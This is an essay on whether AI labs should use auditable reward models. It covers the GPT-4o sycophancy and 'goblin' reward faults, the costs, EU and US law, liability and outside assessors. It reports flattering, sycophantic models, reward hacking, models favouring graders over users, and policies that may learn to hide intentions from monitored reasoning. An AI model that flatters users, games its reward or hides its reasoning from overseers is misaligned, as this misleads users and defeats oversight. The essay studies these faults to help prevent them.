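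Older research studied the effect of enlarging the autoencoder, rather than the model it explains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in 2024 experiments, autoencoders with more features reconstructed a model's activity more accurately. On a 2025 benchmark, however, their usefulness for other tasks often stopped improving or got worse as features were added. The extra features can help an autoencoder reconstruct the activity without representing anything a person would recognise, so a lab can't count on removing the loss by adding features.

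### Building in the concepts from the start

The most encouraging evidence comes from language models built from the start to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept module just before the layer that predicts the next token. The module splits the network's activity into contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, a set of unnamed ones and a remainder. The team works at Guide Labs, which sells such models.

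They trained models with and without the module across a roughly thousandfold range of computing, then fitted the best loss at each budget C to

loss ∝ C^α.

For standard language models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. By that fit, a thousandfold increase in computing cuts the loss by 34% for the ordinary models and 38% for the interpretable ones. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty for interpretability as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. Their measures of interpretability also improved with more computing.

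The improvement is steeper partly because the module takes up so much of a small model. The list of concepts stays the same length, so the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. The team's largest model, Steerling-8B, has no matching model without the module to compare it with. It scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, but those models also differed in other ways.

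As the base model grows, the added parts make up a smaller share of the parameters, but this would matter less for reward models like ArmoRM and the sparse mixture, whose added parts are already small. The sparse mixture's loss seemed to come from the penalty that keeps its experts distinct, and that penalty doesn't weaken as the base model grows.

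## What labs use and who bears the cost

If larger models don't reliably remove the transparency tax, someone has to bear it, and for now the companies that train the models decide who. These companies describe many of their reward signals in papers and blog posts. OpenAI has also published two detailed accounts of reward signals that taught its models unintended behavior.

### The reward signals labs disclose

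Labs use automatic checks wherever a program can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as for maths problems or code that has to pass tests. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used 21 training environments in the main reinforcement learning stage for one of its models, covering areas such as maths, coding and puzzles, and released most of them. These checks are also the easiest rewards to audit, because anyone can read the test. The choice between auditable and opaque reward models therefore matters mainly for advice, essays and conversation.

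Labs traditionally trained a scalar reward model on human choices for these tasks, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has stopped doing so. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a policy that uses rubrics to judge answers itself, while reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. An auditor could read the rubrics, but the judge that applies them changes during training, so the same rubrics could give the same answer a different score a week later.

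Moonshot, another Chinese company, did something similar with its Kimi K2 model. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the team first trained the model on open and in-house preference data so it could judge competently, then had it compare pairs of its own answers against three rubrics. One rule forbids opening an answer with praise, according to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean. For the later Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one.

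*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a separate judge. The company started from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used reinforcement learning to teach it to discuss two answers, score each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and rank them. For Nemotron 3 Super, the judge also had to follow written principles. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a judge that Ai2 used for a model that searches the web and writes long reports. The judge gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item of a rubric.

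Alibaba's Qwen team kept a scalar reward model, trained on human preferences, for requests that have no reference answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for more than 20 kinds of task. Rules score some answers, and a language model compares others with a reference answer.

OpenAI combines several reward signals but hasn't published a full list. Sodhi and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say its reward models learn from millions of human judgements and can pick up behaviour that the company doesn't fully understand.

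Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published less recent detail. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against written principles, and a preference model learns from its choices. People can read the principles, but the preference model is still opaque. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on its open Gemma 3 models lists code tests and maths answers as sources of reward, along with reward models trained on human feedback. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes a reward model trained on human preferences. All three may use something different now.

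| Model | Reward for open-ended answers | Reason the lab gives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy as judge, with rubrics | Better performance from few human labels |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Separate judge that reasons | Generalises better, less reward hacking |
| Nemotron 3 Super | The same, with written principles | Control over identity and safety behaviour |
| DR Tulu | Judge that scores rubric items | Less judge bias, more consistent scores |
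| Qwen3 | Scalar model if there is no reference answer | Covers more kinds of request, improves engagement and helpfulness |

None of these reasons is auditability, although NVIDIA's wish to control its model's behaviour comes close. No lab appears to have publicly weighed an auditable reward model against a higher-scoring opaque one. The closest case is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), in which NVIDIA compared ordinary scalar models with models that could use people's written reasons. NVIDIA went on to use a model that combined two ways of training a scalar model and scored 94.1 on the first RewardBench, the highest score at the time. But NVIDIA was looking for accuracy and didn't discuss what an auditor might gain from the written reasons.

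By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had switched to a judge that writes out its reasons, again because it expected better results. DeepSeek gave much the same explanation. A lab that believes the more readable design is also the better one doesn't expect to lose points by choosing it. Alibaba's reasons for keeping a scalar model have to be inferred, but a model that scores an answer in a single pass takes little compute to run, and the company had the preference data to train one.

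NVIDIA and Ai2 are the most open of these labs. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release the models' weights, software and recipes, along with all the data it has the right to redistribute. It had already released the Nemotron-4-340B reward model, and Ai2 has published scalar models from its RewardBench 2 research. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's reward models private, but Sodhi and colleagues published excerpts from the rubrics they extracted. With a design like DeepSeek's, anyone who has the policy's weights has something close to the judge, but would still need the rubrics to reproduce its scores.

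### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was too flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the reward had changed.

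OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. An update to ChatGPT added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

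A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the main signal is sound. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer wins as long as

0.3 × (1 − w) > 0.4 × w.

This is true when the weight w is below about 0.43. Training favours candour at w = 0.4 and flattery at w = 0.5, although neither signal has changed.

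OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT‑4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though many may not have used the new version during the few days it was available. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the update endorsed harmful statements. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one case in which it affirmed a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. Nobody has published a count of the people it harmed.

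By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Afterwards, the company promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy
- let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good
- offer some users an optional early trial
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction
- publish the known limitations of each update.

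These changes would help catch a bad policy before release, but none of them would make the reward signals easier to read.

### What a readable reward model would have shown

OpenAI's reward was already fairly readable at the top level, since staff knew they had added a signal based on user ratings. But they apparently didn't know how strongly it would favour agreement, and they couldn't have learned this from its name. Similarly, an auditor can see ArmoRM's "helpfulness" rating without knowing what raised it.

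Inspecting the thumbs signal would plausibly have exposed the fault. ARGO later extracted a rubric from the ordinary users' reward model, and it listed a preference for a confident tone that confirmed the user's view. However, Sodhi and colleagues already knew about GPT-4o's sycophancy, and they describe the sycophancy in the rubric as mild. An auditor in April 2025 would have had to guess that a mild preference could become a serious fault after training.

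Tracking the policy's score on each signal separately might have given OpenAI a better warning. If the score on the thumbs signal kept rising while the score on the main signal stalled or fell, someone could have read the latest answers to find out why. OpenAI could have done this without making either signal auditable.

The testers' doubts were vague, and a written list of what the new signal rewarded would have given them something specific to point to. But even that might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI would still have had to weigh the list against a trial in which users liked the model. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

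### A reward for goblins

A later fault was less harmful but took much longer to trace. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality.

The company didn't find the connection until it investigated again after GPT-5.4. Answers in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. Researchers then compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher.

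OpenAI had applied this reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other answers and grew there at nearly the same relative rate. The company also reused some of the policy's answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when researchers found the cause, and its training data contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

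Reading the criteria for the reward might not have revealed the fault. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, and didn't mention goblins. A judge could have honestly praised every mention of goblins as playful. An auditor would have been more likely to find the fault with a method such as CoCo or WIMHF, which looks for patterns in winning answers.

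### What a lab pays for an auditable model

Besides the benchmark points, usually three at most, a lab pays mainly for labelling and computing. Labelling costs vary a lot with the design.

Explaining a choice or rating several qualities takes longer than just picking an answer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, had three to five people judge each pair of answers, and NVIDIA published their written reasons. About 22% of the pairs had no overall winner because people disagreed, so NVIDIA needed roughly four to six judgements for every pair with a winner.

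The creative-writing test that Wang, Liu and colleagues built to measure judges' reasons had a similar yield. Three people annotated each of 350 samples, and the team kept the 207 on which all three agreed, which works out to about five annotations per usable sample. Much of this work goes into making the labels reliable, which would also help a scalar model. Auditability adds only the time that people spend on their reasons, and the team argues that having to give reasons makes people judge more carefully.

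The earlier estimate of about $500,000 for a typical preference-data contract indicates the scale of spending, but not how much written reasons add to it. NVIDIA's more recent dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,500 labelled examples with written feedback, according to *RRC* (2026).

A rubric-guided judge may reduce labelling costs. DeepSeek says its judge needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas OpenAI's reward models learn from millions. Somebody still has to write the rubrics and check that they work, and DeepSeek doesn't say how much that costs.

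Judges that reason cost far more to run than scalar models, and a lab may accept a noisier reward to save money. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with such a judge, the model generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16. With 128 prompts in a training step, this cut the judgements per step from 15,360 to 2,048.

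The drawback of this saving is that each answer's score now averages two comparisons instead of 15. If the judge's errors were independent, the random error in each score would be about 2.7 times as large. A scalar model would also have made 2,048 assessments per step, one per answer, but without writing any reasoning.

### What others pay for an opaque model

Users live with a fault until somebody notices it. The sycophantic GPT-4o was available for about four days. The goblins lasted for months, though a stray goblin in an answer is at worst annoying. OpenAI says more people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which makes a fault like sycophancy more dangerous than in a tool for writing code.

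Developers who build on a model inherit its habits. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, employees immediately noticed the model mentioning goblins, and the company added an instruction to suppress this. A developer using the same model in another product might have had to spot the habit and write a similar instruction. This is easy for goblins, but a tendency to agree with the user is harder to notice and probably harder to remove with an instruction.

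Faults can also spread when developers share a reward model. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA built its judge from the same Alibaba Qwen model and data as the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, using a similar training recipe. If the judges overrate something, both models may learn it. Some of the judges' preferences could come from Qwen, since reward models tend to inherit values from the language models they start from. A judge with readable reasons can still have these faults, but the next developer can check for them before reusing it.

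The work of finding out what a reward model favours falls on outside researchers, and there is a lot of it even when the model is open. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed 1,500 human judgements to test five suspected biases. With a private reward model, outsiders can't score even one answer. They have to infer the reward from the finished chatbot, as *IR³* attempts to do, or study open reward models and hope that the results carry over. No outside group appears to have publicly reconstructed the reward model of a leading AI company. OpenAI's staff could use ARGO on the company's reward model because they had access to its scores.

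When a lab publishes its data, others save the cost of collecting it. Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba built their main test of judges' reasons from explanations that NVIDIA had paid for, and NVIDIA built its judge from Alibaba's model. A lab deciding whether to pay for explanations has little reason to count these savings, because they go to its competitors.

### What a lab gets back

A lab's strongest private reason to accept a lower-scoring but auditable reward model is faster debugging. OpenAI took months to connect the goblins to the Nerdy personality. If the reward model had come with a reliable list of the patterns it favoured, the first investigation might have found the cause. OpenAI evidently values such information, because the investigation led it to build new tools for auditing model behaviour. But those tools examine opaque models after training, and nobody appears to have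 measured whether engineers find faults faster with a reward model designed to be auditable.

Steering is easier to demonstrate. NVIDIA chose written principles for Nemotron 3 Super because they let the company guide the model's behaviour on identity and safety. Moonshot can discourage one kind of flattery with a rule against opening a response with praise, and could change the rule without collecting new preference data. The rule is narrow, though, and wouldn't stop a model from endorsing a bad decision later in the response.

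NVIDIA's control of length in Nemotron 3 Nano is a good example of what a readable reward offers. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, mostly because it wrote more reasoning before each answer. NVIDIA changed the reward to

reward = judge's score + 0.5 × t + 0.5 × a,

where t measures how short the reasoning is compared with the other attempts at the same prompt, and a does the same for the final answer. Each measure is one point higher for the shortest attempt than for the longest. The shortest reasoning therefore gains half a point over the longest, on a judge's scale that mostly runs from 1 to 5. NVIDIA added further bonuses for the shortest attempts if their quality was high. The model's verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

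Anyone on the team can see how much this formula rewards brevity, and change it. A lab could add the same terms to an opaque reward model, but would find it harder to decide how large to make them, because the model might already favour long answers by an unknown amount.

The evidence that auditable reward models prevent failed training runs is mostly indirect. GPT-5.5 picked up a fault that an earlier diagnosis could have prevented, but its training run did not fail. Sodhi and colleagues recommend reading a reward model's rubric before a large run, while the data and the reward are still easy to change. Better reasons from a reward model may also improve the policy directly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts, policies trained with it did 7% better on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of chatbot answers.

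All these benefits depend on the lab wanting to fix the fault. It has reason to remove goblins, which users find odd and employees can easily spot. But users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model. A lab that judged the update by short-term satisfaction would have counted the flattery as an improvement and had little reason to adopt a reward model that exposed it.

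## What law, liability and outside assessors could change

An AI lab that counts only its own costs may keep an opaque reward model even when its users would be better off with an auditable one. The lab gains by switching to the auditable model if

v × t + c < (p₀ − p₁) × h + s.

On the left, t is the transparency tax in benchmark points, v is how much money a point is worth to the lab, and c is the extra spending on labels and computing. On the right, p₀ is the chance that a serious fault reaches users with the opaque model, p₁ is the same chance with the auditable one, h is what such a fault would cost the lab, and s is what the auditable model saves the lab on compliance.

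Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's auditable reward model scores two points lower than its opaque one. Each point is worth $3 million, and the extra labels and computing cost $4 million, so choosing the auditable model costs the lab $10 million. Auditing cuts the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 6%. A fault would do $500 million of harm, but the lab would bear only $100 million of it, in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The lab would therefore save an expected $4 million on faults, plus $1 million on compliance. That total of $5 million is less than the $10 million cost, so the lab keeps the opaque model. If it had to pay for all the harm, the benefit would be $21 million and it would switch.

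| Change (invented numbers) | Given up | Gained | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $5m | Opaque |
| Courts make the lab bear half the harm | $10m | $11m | Auditable |
| Rules make the opaque model $7m dearer to document | $10m | $12m | Auditable |
| Rivals must switch too, so a point is worth only $0.4m | $4.8m | $5m | Auditable |

The last row matters because labs value benchmark points partly as an advantage over rivals. If a rule lowered every lab's score by about two points, none would fall behind.

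The assumed drop from 10% to 6% is the hardest number to replace with real data, because nobody has measured how many faults an auditable reward model prevents. If the drop were only one percentage point, the benefit would be $6 million even counting everyone's losses, and forcing the lab to switch would waste money.

### What the European Union asks

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring information about reward models. Article 53 makes providers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation. *Annex XI* lists what it must contain, including the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a chatbot trained with RLHF, an honest description of that objective has to mention the reward model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe in detail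 any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning".

A lab can meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a form to fill in. The form calls for much less detail than the law's wording suggests. It recommends 400 words for the whole training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and another 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. The sample answer describes training the model on human preferences "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful, without specifying what those people preferred.

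Few people can read the answer. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request it, and national authorities can request it through the AI Office. Each request must state its purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must protect trade secrets. The form doesn't list companies that build products on the model as recipients of this part. The code only encourages labs to consider publishing some of their documentation.

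A description of an opaque reward model would almost certainly satisfy the Act, which requires a lab to document its design. A lab could truthfully write that it trained a scalar model on two million comparisons, then trained the chatbot to score higher on that model without moving too far from its starting point. That description is already more specific than the sample, and it would be accurate even if the lab didn't know that the reward model overrates long answers.

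Annex XI requires labs to describe their methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the training data, where applicable. A regulator could argue that this covers preference data, in which case a lab would have to report whether it had used a method like WIMHF. But a lab could comply by running and describing a modest check, without changing its reward model.

The duties took effect in August 2025. According to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, from SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore already demand a new model's documentation, and the code's signatories agree to supply further information if the office needs it. An official could ask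 what a lab's own audits had found, and a lab that had never run any would have nothing to hand over, so for now the Act gives labs a slight incentive not to audit.

Under the code, companies that build on a model can request any further information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and the lab should normally answer within 14 days. A developer of a counselling app could ask whether the lab knows of any tendency in the model to agree with users. The answer would be more useful if the lab had examined its reward model, but trade-secret protections apply to these requests too.

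### State laws and federal bills

American law has focused on catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks, which are company plans for handling severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly attributes this to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which state legislators turned from liability towards transparency.

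California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, along with a report on each new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer doesn't have to include what the model was rewarded for in training. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows the same approach.

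Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these include cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A badly designed reward could cause such an incident, and investigators might then examine the reward model. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident, because the laws define catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident.

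Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would examine models | Main power or duty | Reaches reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties | Possibly, through the evaluators and through lawsuits |
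| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Only if the regulator asks |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator asks |

None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe concerns reward models specifically. The bills mostly provide for tests of the finished model, which a lab could pass whatever kind of reward model it used in training.

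The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change the inequality, because its liability rule would raise h, the lab's own cost when a model goes wrong. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could ask to see how a model's rewards work. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Whether those auditors look at reward models will depend on their contracts.

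### What a court could do with readable criteria

Lawsuits can raise h without a new law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to the Tech Policy Press article *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

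A case about misleading the public depends heavily on what the company knew. Suppose a lab's reward model had a readable rubric that gave a high weight to "affirms the user's feelings" and a low one to "challenges false beliefs". A plaintiff's lawyers could obtain it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, and argue that the company had chosen, in writing, to reward the conduct that hurt their client. It would be much harder to show a jury the same thing using an opaque model's weights.

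The same rubric could help the defence if it showed, for example, that the company had penalised encouragement of delusions from the start, that the penalty carried substantial weight, and that an engineer had increased that weight after a worrying test. With only a scalar model, the company would have to rely on its test results and on what its staff said they meant to reward. The defence would be weaker if the chatbot's behaviour didn't match the rubric, which could easily happen, since a judge model's written reasons don't always explain its verdicts.

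Readable criteria create the most legal risk for a lab that finds a fault and doesn't fix it. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove that the original product was defective, but they don't protect an audit that the company read and ignored before anyone was hurt. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lab not to commission the audit.

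That advice has its own risks. Companies with opaque reward models still produce emails, test results and minutes, and OpenAI itself disclosed that it had no launch test for sycophancy. A court can also find a company negligent for failing to investigate a danger it should have foreseen. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. This is close to the inequality above, except that the loss includes harm to everyone, not just the lab's share.

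In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed. Papers reporting that an auditable reward model scores lower by a point or less would help to show this. Causation would be harder to prove, because there is little evidence that an auditable reward model would have stopped a particular chatbot from encouraging a particular delusion. Courts have also yet to settle how product law applies to chatbots.

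### What outside assessors can see

An outside assessor could examine a reward model without the lab publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting assessors in. The company says it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. It has instead started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

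The announcement doesn't mention reward models. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an earlier pledge by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded assessors would help to assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A reward model is part of a training pipeline, so the pledge covers it in principle.

Gyges doubts that the arrangement is much of a check, because METR has close social ties to the labs and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They matter less when METR is looking for faults that Anthropic wants to fix, such as a reward for a verbal tic, than when it is looking for faults that are profitable.

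The public may also learn little of what assessors see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. It could well redact a list of what its reward models favour for the same reason.

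OpenAI's programme goes into more detail about training. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may get model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

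| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Bearing on reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training gave models a reason to subvert safeguards | Direct, if it can see how graders score answers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Indirect, through samples of the policy's behaviour |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Indirect, through the tests |
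| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Possible, but the stated aim is to monitor and debug training runs |

None of the quoted terms mentions reward models. Apollo's assignment comes closest, since deciding whether training encouraged subversion requires finding out what that training rewarded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI showed models increasingly favouring what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at the company. The materials promised for the first stage include relevant training data and records of interventions in training, which could show when the company changed a reward. It isn't clear that Apollo will also be able to submit new answers to a reward model and see the scores at that stage, which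 an assessor would need to do to test the model for bias.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. The review could show that these tests miss some kinds of reward hacking, but testing the policy model can reveal a fault only after training has produced it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has limited its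 conclusions.

Outsiders have already reviewed one mistake in how a lab set up its rewards. During some of its training, OpenAI accidentally let the language models that graded a policy read the policy's private reasoning. A policy trained this way might learn to hide bad intentions from its reasoning. OpenAI analysed the damage, and in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis. Redwood adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Because the fault lay in what the graders could see, an assessor could have found it by reading the training code, without an auditable reward model.

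### How lenders came to give reasons

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific, principal reasons. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation says that if the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored. It also suggests ways to choose them, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed.

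| Factor (invented numbers) | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 33 | 8 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 28 | None |

This lender would tell the applicant that payment history was the main reason and the length of the credit history the second. The method suits a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Lenders have used scorecards for decades, and Fair Isaac, now called FICO, was selling them in the 1950s, before the law required lenders to give reasons. Scorecards were also cheap and stable, but the duty to give reasons made them harder to replace with a model that people couldn't read.

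When lenders did want more complex models, some developers designed them so that their scores could be explained. In 2018, the credit bureau Equifax began marketing a neural network in which each factor can push the score in only one direction. A missed payment, for example, can never raise a score. This constraint makes it much easier to say what lowered a score. The same year, FICO ran a contest in which teams had to explain a black-box model of home-equity lending. A team including Cynthia Rudin submitted a readable model instead. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Rudin and Joanna Radin, reports that the readable model was about as accurate as the black boxes.

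Other lenders kept complex models and fitted explanations afterwards, often with Shapley values, which divide a score among the factors according to how much each one changes it on average. Regulators neither banned this nor gave it general approval. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender must give accurate reasons however complicated its algorithm is. The bureau noted that explanations fitted afterwards only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A later administration can withdraw the circular because it is guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the law itself.

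Researchers at FinRegLab, a non-profit, and Stanford University tested explanation tools on lending models. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind a refusal and others did not, so a lender that buys one still has to check it. *RewardExplainer* had a similar problem, as more than half of the reasons it proposed failed when tested on edited answers.

The precedent supports requiring accurate reasons without dictating the model's design, but it doesn't show that reward models could meet such a rule as cheaply. A lending model's inputs are recorded facts such as income and missed payments, whereas an attribute such as "helpfulness" is itself the output of an opaque network. A refused borrower can also read the reasons, spot an error in the credit file and complain. A reward model's scores go only to the model being trained, so an auditor would have to look for patterns across millions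 of them.

Lending law also has a rule that could address a lawyer's objection to an audit. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending in mystery shoppers, can keep the results out of court if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, not existing loan files. A similar rule for AI labs could protect the results of a reward-model audit if the lab fixed the fault, while leaving the rubric itself open to discovery. However, injured users might lose their best evidence of what the lab knew.

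### The case for and against a mandate

The argument for requiring auditable reward models is that labs ignore harm to other people, and that no lab wants to give up leaderboard points alone. A rule that applies to every lab deals with both problems. It would be worth having even if it lowered scores by two points, provided it prevented many serious faults.

The main objection to requiring named scores or written reasons today is that researchers have only begun to check the explanations these designs produce. A lab could comply by using a multi-attribute model that put most of its weight on "overall quality", or a reasoning judge, which in Raychev and colleagues' experiments usually trained a worse policy than an answer-only judge did. Once companies had built their compliance departments around such designs, the designs might be hard to replace with better ones.

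A mandate would also need to define "reward model" in a way that labs couldn't evade. DeepSeek's policy model judges its own answers, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal came from users. A lab could also use an opaque scorer to choose training examples, then train on them without reinforcement learning. A rule that covered only separate scoring models would miss all three.

Critics' frequent warning that people will game published criteria is less convincing for reward models than for credit scoring. Firms have sold customers a place as an authorised user on a stranger's well-run credit card, because the stranger's record would raise the customer's score. With a reward model, the policy is most likely to game the score, and it learns from the scores whether or not anyone publishes the criteria. Publication could still help someone plant misleading feedback in a lab's data or find kinds of harmful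 request that the criteria overlooked.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, and auditable designs strengthen it further. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that someone could pass on in a few sentences. A set of two million comparisons is valuable only in bulk, so a lab can let assessors analyse it on the lab's own computers and limit how much data leaves those machines. A good rubric is closer to the second kind, because an assessor could memorise the important parts and repeat them to a competitor. A lab that had spent years refining its rubrics would therefore have more to lose from an inspection than one with a scalar model, whose billions of weights nobody could memorise.

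Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before assessors can join a rival would reduce this risk. A narrower duty, modelled on lending rules, would also reduce it: a lab could use any reward model but would have to tell regulators accurately what its rewards favour. To check what the lab reported, an assessor would need to submit test answers and see the scores, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with open models. A scalar model could score their 500 pairs in minutes, and the assessor would learn whether it overrated length or flattery without taking copies of any weights or rubrics.
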